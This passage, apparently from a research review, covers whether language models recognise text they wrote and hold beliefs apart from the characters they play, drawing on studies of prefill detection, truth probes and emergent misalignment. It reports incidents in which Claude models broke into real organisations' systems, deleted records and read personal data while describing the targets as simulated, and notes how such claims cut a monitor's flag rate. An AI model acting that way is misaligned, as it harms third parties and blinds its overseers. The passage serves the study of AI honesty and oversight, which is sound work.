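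The experiments varied the turn, the author and the character separately, and all three made a difference.

| What varied | What lowered entropy |
|---|---|
| Turn | Putting a text in the assistant's turn instead of the user's |
| Author | Using the model's own answer instead of another model's |
| Character | Having the model read a text as the same character it played when writing it |

When the researchers told all five models to write and read as pirates, each still had lower entropy on its own pirate text than on the others', so the effect of authorship persists when the character changes. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as the default assistant, probably because chat training gives it far more practice at being the assistant than at being a pirate.

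Training also changed how much the effect depended on the turn. OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed almost no effect before chat training. After training on example answers, it had lower entropy on its own text only in the assistant's turn. After further training on which of two answers people or graders prefer, the effect also appeared in the user's turn and in text without tags. The effect also grew with model size, from near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

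Low entropy is weak evidence that a model represents text as its own. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal signal of surprise, which measures how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. The model became more confident when steered towards low surprise and less confident when steered towards high surprise. A model's own text usually produces little surprise, so this signal could cause the effect even if the model has no representation that means "I wrote this". A passage memorised from training also gives low entropy, even though someone else wrote it.

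### When a model disowns a word

Prefilling a model's answer allows a more exact test, because researchers know which words the model did not produce. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to read a sentence and immediately give the word it brought to mind. He prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

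Lindsey then repeated the test with the same visible text, but added a vector for the concept "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefill. The model now tended to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind.

A model could judge whether it meant a word by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said. It could also compare the word with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say. The result supports the second method, because the added vector changed those activations but not the text. Two controls make this more convincing. Adding the vector after the prefill, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also ran the experiment with the vector for an unrelated concept, to check that the effect didn't come from just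 any disturbance.

Lindsey tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured the apology rate, the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. The rate fell most when he added the vector in a layer slightly more than halfway through the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reduction, and many other models showed a smaller one. In a different test from the same work, Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept that Lindsey had added to its activations, and it succeeded about 20% of the time.

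The added vector is artificial, since no such vector occurs in training. G. and Lindsey got a similar result in Llama-3.1-70B using the model's own activations. They paired open requests with specific ones, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". Chat models tend to select a topic before they generate the first word of an answer, and the researchers reasoned that a record of this choice might remain at the tokens of the request. They had the model answer, replaced the stored keys and values at the request with those from the paired request, and then had the model report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

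| What happened | Normal report | Report after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a food freely, and the researchers put in the record from the haggis request | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| The researchers prefilled "Haggis is" and put in the record from the haggis request | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The replacement caused false reports of a prefill in all eight topics they tested, though in some topics only when they made the replacement at certain points. They tested the opposite change on the five topics where the model reliably noticed a short prefill. The model's probability of reporting one was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the change, and it fell to below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

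The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, as the model began to assess itself. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it has to say whether it wrote the answer, rather than look up a verdict it stored while writing. The comparison doesn't use the surprise signal that affects confidence. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy, the model's report stayed the same, but the rest of the change had the full effect. This may explain why Ackerman and Panickssery found that a text's predictability was a poor guide to whether their model would claim to have written it.

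A monitor can therefore get conflicting results from confidence and an explicit report on the same text. A model's report that it wrote something can also mean only that the text matches what it was about to say, which is true of a prefill that happens to match its plan. The evidence that the model compares text with a stored plan comes from short answers to simple requests, where there is a single word or topic to compare. The researchers did not test whether this comparison works in long tasks, where the model's writing is mixed with files and web pages.

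### How often models notice inserted text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models recognize text that they didn't write, without changing the models' activations. They asked each model to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of the assistant's text had come from someone else.

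Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that was its own. The detection rate depended heavily on the prompt, and rose to 95% for text inserted in the reasoning with the most effective prompts.

Models could also return to their usual preference without reporting an insertion, or report one and still go along with it. In Claude Opus 4.5, this happened in 32% to 40% of cases.

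| Where the text was inserted | Reported the insertion but followed it | Returned to its usual answer without reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| As an earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

An unfamiliar style mainly made models report that text had been inserted, while an unfamiliar preference mainly made them return to their usual answer. A model may therefore return to its usual answer because the text conflicts with its preferences, without having detected that someone else wrote it.

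In longer tasks, models' answers also depended on clues that have little to do with authorship. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own work from other models' on programming tasks but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. The testing software had left hidden formatting marks in some transcripts. Opus 4.5 mentioned these marks as a reason for its judgement, and removing them substantially changed the results.

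GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing almost all of the work, including most of the successful work it had done.

This makes a model's claims about authorship least useful in cases of serious misconduct, where a monitor would most need them. When Wang and colleagues inserted earlier turns in which the assistant had seriously misbehaved, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned them 88% of the time. But they had no comparable transcripts in which the model had really misbehaved, because such behaviour is hard to produce on demand. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether the model recognised that someone else had written those turns or would have disowned the misconduct even if it had written them itself.

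## What could count as the model's own belief or act

Researchers can check a model's claims about authorship because they know which words they inserted. Nobody has a similar record of which beliefs are a model's own. The same model can tell one user that the Earth is round and, while playing a flat-earther, tell another that it is flat. To test whether a model represents its own stance apart from its characters' stances, researchers first have to decide what "its own" means. There are at least four candidates:

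- whatever the network represents as true
- the stance of the persona that is now speaking
- the stance of the default assistant, the character that answers when nobody has asked for another one
- what the system does in the world, whatever persona it plays

The table shows how they apply to the sentence "I moved the client's money and told her the account was frozen," assuming that the narrator is summarising a real case and that everyone who speaks about real events is telling the truth.

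| Frame | What the network represents as true | Stance of the speaking persona | Stance of the default assistant | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrator reports Marta's words | Marta moved the money | Marta said she moved it | Marta moved the money | Handles text |
| Marta speaks in a story | It happened only in the story | "I moved it" | It happened only in the story | Handles text |
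| A user speaks of himself | The user moved it | None, as the user is speaking | The user moved it | Handles text |
| The assistant plays Marta | It happened only in the game | "I moved it" | It happened only in the game | Writes text, and moves money if the game has a working bank connection |
| The assistant reports its tool calls | The system moved it | "I moved it" | "I moved it" | Moved the money and lied to the client |

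Here, the default assistant's statements match what the network represents as true only because the assistant is honest and well informed. They would differ if training had taught the assistant to deny something the network represents as true.

### What the network represents as true

The network represents things that it shouldn't count as believing, such as what a character in a story thinks is in a pitcher. So although the network seems the obvious owner of a belief because it produces every character, a representation would need some further property to count as the network's own belief.

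In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed the four conditions that Mendozza and Søgaard later tested, and gave a reason for each. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model performs well. This condition applies only to settled questions that the model should be able to answer. Without coherence, nobody could tell which view the model holds. Uniformity lets researchers read beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer. Use matters because beliefs should guide what a model writes. For example, a model might recommend taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shifted its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it uses the representation.

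The use condition doesn't require honesty, because a liar also does better with true beliefs. None of the conditions is enough on its own. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to be accurate on simple factual statements. When they added statements containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Farquhar and colleagues showed that coherence is also too weak. Another study found different directions for truth in positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets the conditions, in which case they don't think it would be very useful to describe models as having beliefs.

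Some critics object that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training selected for with how the resulting system works. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans often form true beliefs because doing so helps them reproduce.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raised a related objection that this reply doesn't fully answer. They grant that a model may represent the world, even accurately, but argue that a belief must also be held to a standard of truth. A false belief is defective because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are a head chef. In a model trained only to predict text, an internal state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse, so a simple but false picture of the world would not be defective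 if it predicted the text well.

Hofweber and colleagues think further training can change this. They argue that if people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states acquire truthfulness as a goal and can become beliefs. But people mostly reward answers given by the assistant, so beliefs that a network acquired this way would be hard to separate from the default assistant's. The argument also doesn't establish which beliefs the network has while it plays Marta.

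### The persona now speaking

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) denied that a language model has any beliefs beneath the characters it plays. In their account, a chatbot starts from a text that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. They describe this as role-play "all the way down", with no authentic voice of the network behind it. Strictly speaking, they argued, only the characters have beliefs and intentions, as characters in a play do.

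They compare the model to someone who cheats at twenty questions. An honest player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot may instead just give answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object. Similarly, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one. The comparison may fit newer models less well, since G. and Lindsey found that chat models tend to settle on a topic before they write the first word of an answer.

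On this view, there can still be different kinds of falsehood. A model that makes something up will give varying answers when the user regenerates the reply. A model that plays an honest character with outdated information will keep giving the same wrong answer. For example, if its training ended before the 2022 World Cup, it may say France are the champions. A model that plays a deceiver may be just as consistent with one person but tell other people different things. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a dishonest car dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. A tester could detect this deception by playing both buyers.

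The main problem with using the speaking persona as the standard is that it ignores anything in the model that is more stable than the persona. A sincere flat-earther isn't lying, so by this standard a model playing one isn't lying either, even if it would give the correct answer in any other conversation. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that there is nothing more stable, but they wrote mainly about models with no training after pretraining, and they said that further training might start to break down the distinction between the network and its characters.

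In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it, as Sturgeon, Africa and Black explain in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). A model might merely play Marta for an afternoon but have realised the assistant through training. If so, the assistant's beliefs would be the model's own in a way that Marta's are not.

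A model that realises a role can write the same words as one that plays it well, so researchers need evidence beyond the performance itself. They could check whether the model reasons from the character's beliefs when it answers other questions, and whether it defends those beliefs when challenged. They could also use probes to check whether its internal representation of truth changes, as Sturgeon and colleagues did.

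### The assistant as a selected character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also treat the assistant as a character, but extend the account to chat-trained models. A network first learns to simulate many personas from its training text, and further training then selects and refines one of them. They are wary of attributing beliefs to the network, but they consider discussing the assistant's beliefs and goals as reasonable as discussing those of a character in a novel.

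Several findings fit this theory. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. It had apparently learned a fact about a character and used it when playing that character. Other researchers found a direction in a model's activations that separates the assistant from other personas. The same direction exists before chat training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

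Developers train the assistant character most heavily, and users get it unless someone asks for another. This is a practical reason to treat its stance as the model's own, though the choice may seem arbitrary if the assistant is only one character among many. There is also some evidence that the assistant's preferences affect what the model writes outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and a task it disliked if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of this test, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, whereas the version without chat training gave both outcomes about equal probability.

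One possible explanation of this result is that the network itself has acquired the assistant's preferences. Another is that the assistant's traits leak into other characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what, besides the assistant, might be in control. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters but has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character to run, or another human-like character might be playing the assistant. They think the evidence doesn't settle the matter, though it counts against the strongest version of the mask view. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, as a model without chat training might.

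A network that can switch characters would pose a serious problem for any standard based on personas. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob tells the truth and Alice never answers, so neither lies, but the system still conceals information it has.

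### Defining a lie by the default assistant's belief

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define default belief as what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To measure it, they tell the model that it is a helpful assistant and sample five answers to each question. They discard the question if the assistant's answer disagrees with established fact. A later reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, even if the character the model is playing believes what it says.

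For example, a model playing an ancient astronomer may say that the Sun travels around the Earth. The statement is honest if judged by the astronomer's beliefs, but it is a lie under this definition. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the definition for safety reasons, because users receive the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

The definition gives researchers labels that they can check without first working out what the network believes or intends. It also applies the same standard to every persona, so they can test whether a detector follows the assistant's beliefs or the character's. However, it has several costs:

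- It departs from the ordinary meaning of lying. A user who asks for a medieval physician isn't deceived by a medieval diagnosis, and on Searle's account the model isn't asserting anything. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that such replies are not clear examples of deception.
- The default belief matches the truth on every question they kept. Their tests therefore can't separate a detector that reads what the assistant believes from one that reads what is true.
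- It works best for general facts, which don't depend on who states them. Marta's confession contains "I", and the default assistant has no stance on what Marta did in a game that hasn't started. If "I" means the assistant, every first-person line in a role-play could count as a lie.
- It would miss the switch from Alice to Bob. The default assistant would consistently say that it knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics, and the researchers would record that as its belief or discard the question.

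The requirement that the assistant has no incentive to lie raises another problem. Smith and colleagues (2025) worry that calling an answer deceptive assumes facts about the model's beliefs that are hard to establish. Von Klinski and colleagues partly avoid this by using consistent answers in place of those facts. This is reasonable for questions about astronomy, where the assistant has few reasons to lie, but when a question is about the model's own situation or conduct, its answers may be what is in doubt.

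### Real break-ins during a supposed simulation

Incidents disclosed in 2026 illustrate the problem. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each prompt contained a fictional scenario, the task of finding a piece of information hidden on another machine, and a statement that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth case.

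| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
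| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise |

The fictional frame doesn't make these acts a character's. In Anthropic's account, the fiction was about the target and its network, and nothing suggests that the models were playing someone like Marta. Even if they had been, the break-ins would still have happened. Shanahan and colleagues deny that chatbots literally have intentions, but they accept that role-played actions have real consequences once a chatbot can use email or a bank account. They add that a user defrauded by a chatbot would find little comfort in knowing it was only playing a part.

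A standard based only on what the system does ignores what the agent knew, so it can seem too crude. An actor who fires a loaded gun that he reasonably took for a prop has shot someone, but he hasn't committed murder. The fictional frame can therefore affect how we judge an act without changing who performed it. The judgement depends on whether the models really believed that the targets were simulated and whether they had good reason to.

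In July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued the task recklessly.

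The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers showed other copies of the model each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies rated 79% of the outputs as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's written reasoning clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet at only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model stated this from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. It abandoned the original way of publishing the software only when a message explicitly stated that it had reached the public internet.

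The four candidates give different results for Mythos 5. The speaking persona said the targets were simulated. Copies of the same assistant, shown the evidence separately, mostly judged the targets to be real, which is the nearest thing here to a default belief. Readings of the network's activations suggested some unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considered them inconclusive. Only the system's actions are undisputed. The assistant's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. It acknowledged possible real harm in 27% of replies when they called the question private and in 13% otherwise.

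Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed without checking that it had permission. In reruns, evidence that the company was real did not change how often the model acted against the company's system. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. Its behaviour thus depended on whether it believed it had permission, not on whether it believed the scene was fictional. Anthropic was least concerned about the early version of Opus 4.6, partly because that model had tried eight times to abandon the task.

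A claim that the scene is simulated can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when that reasoning was removed. Reading activations instead would not fully solve this, because activations depend only on the network's weights and the text it processes. If a simulation reproduced the internet perfectly, the model would have the same activations during a harmless exercise as during a real attack. A monitor could at best detect whether the model represented the possibility of real harm. Investigators would also need a record of what the system was connected to in order to find out whether the harm was real.

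## Whether role-play changes what a model represents as true

Many Victorian scientists believed that light travels through the luminiferous aether. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will agree with them, although the same model, as the default assistant, says that there is no aether. The third premise of the argument is that models represent their own stance separately from their characters' stances. Whether that is true depends on the model's activations while it speaks as Darwin. If they still mark the claim about the aether as false, a monitor could compare them with the model's words and conclude that the belief is Darwin's. If they mark it as true, the monitor would find no conflict.

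Researchers study this with truth probes, which are linear probes trained on simple statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." A statement's truth score is its position along the probe's direction. Truth probes are usually trained on facts about the real world, unlike the oracle probes in the BigToM experiments, which were trained on facts about fictional people like Noor.

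### How the surrounding text changes a truth score

Truth scores depend on context even without role-play, as Schouten, Bloem and colleagues found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). They gave models with 7 or 13 billion parameters school science questions with answers, sometimes after a related statement. For example, the statement that December falls in New York's winter counts against "June" as the month when New York has its shortest period of daylight. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained on answers without such statements gave the answers an average probability of 0.50 of being true. The average rose to 0.78 after a supporting statement and fell to 0.24 after a contradicting one.

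A careful reader would update in the same way. But an unrelated statement moved the probe's probability about 90% as far as a relevant one, and a string of random characters moved it just as far. When Schouten and colleagues included preceding statements in the probe's training data, both figures fell below 60%. The researchers also moved the activations of a statement in Llama-2-13B away from "true". The probability of answers the statement supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers it contradicted rose. The model therefore uses a statement's position along the truth direction when it computes the probability of what follows.

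In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including facts within novels such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. A high truth score can therefore mean that a statement is true in a well-known story, so the score alone does not show that the model represents the statement as true of the real world.

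### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether truth scores follow the beliefs of the character a model plays. They used ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented figures typical of their time, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, they generated 120 claims that the character would accept and 120 on similar topics that the character would reject. All the claims are false by today's knowledge, so a score that depends only on that knowledge should be similar for both sets.

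They put Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B into character in four ways:

- a prompt that described the character's identity, period, style and knowledge
- up to 32 questions with answers about the character's life, which never named the character
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice
- Open Character Training, in which researchers write a short account of the character's voice and worldview, train the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then train it on the character's reflections about itself

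Llama answered questions about its identity in character 100% of the time with the prompt, 98% of the time after fine-tuning, and only half the time with the 32 biographical answers.

To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues converted each probe's raw scores to a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

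On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, persona fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods that the character accepts by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. On Llama, these falsehoods ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that are true today and that the character would also accept.

Challenging the models' claims gave similar results. Sturgeon and colleagues prefilled the assistant's turn with a claim, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended accepted falsehoods 14% of the time, rejected falsehoods 0.5% of the time and accepted truths 65% of the time. It often gave up a claim while staying in character. For example, it could stop defending the aether while still speaking as Darwin. It defended claims with higher truth scores more often, with the rate rising from about 7% for claims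 one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one standard deviation above it.

Character training had a larger effect. Llama defended 62% of the accepted falsehoods and reasoned from them in 70% of follow-up questions, compared with 35% after persona fine-tuning. It also became 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths. Adding a few old beliefs to the model's present knowledge would not explain those denials.

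### A large gap with almost no rise

In the same experiments, the character prompt raised the probe's raw score for accepted falsehoods relative to rejected ones by 0.86, and persona fine-tuning raised it by 0.93. The gap was positive for all 15 characters in both cases. These figures are not directly comparable with the small rise of 0.05, which they seem to contradict, because the raw scale doesn't run from 0 to 1. The changes for each kind of statement, here measured at layer 30 of Llama, show how the gap arises.

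| Statements | Change with the prompt | Change after persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts true in any period | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| True today, and the character accepts them | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False today, and the character rejects them | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False today, but the character accepts them | −0.91 | −0.07 |

Scores fell for every kind of statement, including obvious truths, but fell least for the accepted falsehoods. After fine-tuning, scores for the accepted falsehoods hardly changed, while those for the rejected falsehoods dropped by 1.67. This left a gap of 1.60 at this layer, even though neither group's scores rose. Chat formatting shifts raw scores for every statement, so the general drop doesn't mean that Llama stopped representing simple facts as true. The pattern in the table is more reliable than the numbers. A probe trained on plain text could not distinguish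 true from false statements in chat format at layer 30, but its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56, where the gaps of 0.86 and 0.93 were measured.

On Llama, only part of the gap comes from the character. With 32 answers from the character's own biography, the gap was 0.88. It was 0.67 when the answers came from other characters' lives, and about 0.33 when they were encyclopaedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica. On Qwen, only the right character's biography produced a positive gap.

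The fairest comparison retrains the probe on each fine-tuned model, since training can change the direction that best separates true from false. With retrained probes, the gap at layer 56 on the calibrated scale was 0.20 after character training and −0.03, effectively zero, after persona fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues also list a rise of 0.124 for character training on Llama beside the rise of 0.05 for persona fine-tuning. But elsewhere they give 0.124 as the gap between the two kinds of falsehood at layer 30, so the two figures measure different things.

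Another probe was 95% accurate at telling falsehoods a character would accept from ones the character would reject, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. The model could therefore represent what Darwin would accept separately from what is true, as the third premise requires. But the probe may only have learned to distinguish superseded theories from claims that nobody respectable ever held.

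### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on harmful examples in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others, which they called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on such advice, the share of its answers to open-ended questions that were misaligned rose from zero to 6%. They then measured truth scores for 13 kinds of false statement. The table shows how much the scores rose for some of these kinds, on the calibrated scale.

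| False statements | Rise on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Denying historical atrocities | 0.29 |
| Praising people responsible for atrocities | 0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0.16 |
| AI systems should dominate people | 0.12 |
| Endorsing crime | 0.07 |
| Endorsing violence | 0.03 |
| Errors about ordinary facts | 0.01 |

The top two kinds average 0.28, which Sturgeon and colleagues compare with 0.05 for persona fine-tuning. The contrast is surprising because the medical training data had nothing to do with historical atrocities, whereas the persona data were meant to turn the model into someone who holds the tested beliefs. The amount of training doesn't explain the contrast. When the researchers trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and number of examples as for the matching misaligned model, the rise was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the misaligned model. The Lovelace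 model defended 3% of its claims, and the misaligned model defended 46%.

The misalignment training also rotated the truth direction, leaving it with a cosine similarity of 0.58 to the original, compared with 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. The rotation did not cause this result, because the original probe showed an even larger rise for atrocity denial (0.48). Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes how the model represents the world.

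The behavioural tests support this less clearly. The misaligned Llama defended 56% of false statements and reasoned from 82%, but these rates cover all 13 kinds of statement. The rates were high even for errors about ordinary facts, although the truth scores of those errors had hardly changed. The model seems to have become prone to defending and reasoning from false claims in general, not particularly those that its activations now represented as truer.

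Other evidence suggests that misaligned models may not simply have come to believe bad things. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless falsehoods, such as a false outcome of a recent event. In one version of the training data, the answers came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, the answers described a coherent world in which it had happened. Both versions taught the model to state the falsehood. The less the trained model's truth score moved towards the falsehood, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions (a correlation of 0.96 across 11 facts in the first version, leaving out one outlier). The coherent-world data caused less misalignment than the first version for 11 of the 12 facts.

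By this account, a model becomes misaligned by asserting what it still represents as false, rather than by changing its beliefs. Both findings can hold because they concern different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured truth scores for the trained fact, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured them for historical claims absent from the medical data. A model could keep representing the trained advice as bad while its truth scores for atrocity denial shift, but nobody has measured both in the same model.

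The phenomenon may also be unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models can repeatedly become misaligned and then realigned, and that its internal measures did not reliably change when behaviour did. These measures described training updates, so the result doesn't directly contradict the shift in truth scores. But it weakens the case for calling that shift a new worldview, because a worldview should last.

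### Answers that reverse during a conversation

Persona fine-tuning hardly moved the truth scores of a character's beliefs, but an ordinary conversation can reverse them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They trained probes on questions with yes-or-no answers and read the activations at the answer. Since they supplied the answers themselves, they could score both "Yes" and "No" to the same question. They summed up the results in a margin:

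margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

The sum runs over a set of questions *q*, where *a*⁺ is the right answer to *q*, *a*⁻ is the wrong one, and φ is the probe's raw score. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe marks the wrong answers as true.

Lampinen and colleagues reversed an ordinary probe with a simple prompt, in which the user announced that it was "opposite day", asked for the opposite of every real answer, and gave two examples. The probe's margin for science questions turned negative. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) supports that suspicion. According to Ying and colleagues,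 it found that probes follow the instructed answer when a model is told to deceive.

Lampinen's team therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, labelling the right answer as true even when the prompt called for the wrong one. They then applied the new probe to two conversations written in advance. In one, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot describes the power of chakras, the body's supposed centres of spiritual energy, and ends by calling itself a god.

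The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but it became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations). The chakra conversation is the clearer case, since philosophers disagree about consciousness. Gemma's answers also changed. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. Unlike with the historical characters, its answers therefore agreed with what the probe classified as true. The effect was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version, and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

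These reversals look like temporary shifts rather than lasting changes of belief. In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores moved back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. In the chakra conversation, adding a final exchange where the chatbot criticised its earlier replies moved the margin much of the way back. Lampinen's team interpreted this as role-play, meaning that the activations fit the part the model has at that moment.

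Stories changed the scores far less than the conversations did. The user asked for a science fiction story, the assistant wrote one, and the questions followed. The scores hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested. For Marta's confession, this suggests that a truth score might change when the assistant plays her but not when it writes a story about her. However, the comparison is imperfect because each story was a single reply, while in the conversations the assistant kept returning to its claims over several turns.

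### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies found that when a model plays a role, it represents claims that fit the role as closer to true. Their results differ on whether this shift is large enough to change how the model classifies those claims, from false to true. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Historical characters | Role-play conversations |
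|---|---|---|
| Where the tested claim appears | In the user's turn | In the assistant's turn, as an answer |
| What comes before it | A prompt, biographical answers or training | Several turns in which the assistant discusses the topic |
| What the probe learned from | Plain statements | Answers with and without opposite day |
| Models | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Mainly Gemma 3 27B |

A claim in the user's turn is for the model to assess, while an answer in the assistant's turn is part of the role. Sturgeon and colleagues say that moving their statements to the assistant's turn did not significantly change the results, but the appendix they cite describes a different check and gives no figures for this comparison.

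*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt can change truth scores in the assistant's turn. The researchers gave models false facts, such as a wrong formula for gravity, either in a prompt or by training on invented documents. In both cases, truth probes favoured the false fact strongly when the assistant answered with a multiple-choice letter and moderately when it wrote out a sentence. A prompt that encouraged the model to question its beliefs lowered the scores more for facts from a prompt than for facts from training.

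The length of the conversation can't be the whole explanation, because the scores in the staged argument changed with every switch of sides. The assistant's earlier assertions may matter more. In the chakra conversation, it had argued for the claims that the questions tested, and general facts it had not discussed kept their scores. Darwin's prompt described his style and knowledge, and his training answers covered subjects such as smells that bring back memories, so the model had little occasion to defend the aether. Character training starts from an account of the character's worldview, and it moved the scores further. Schouten and colleagues also found signs that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

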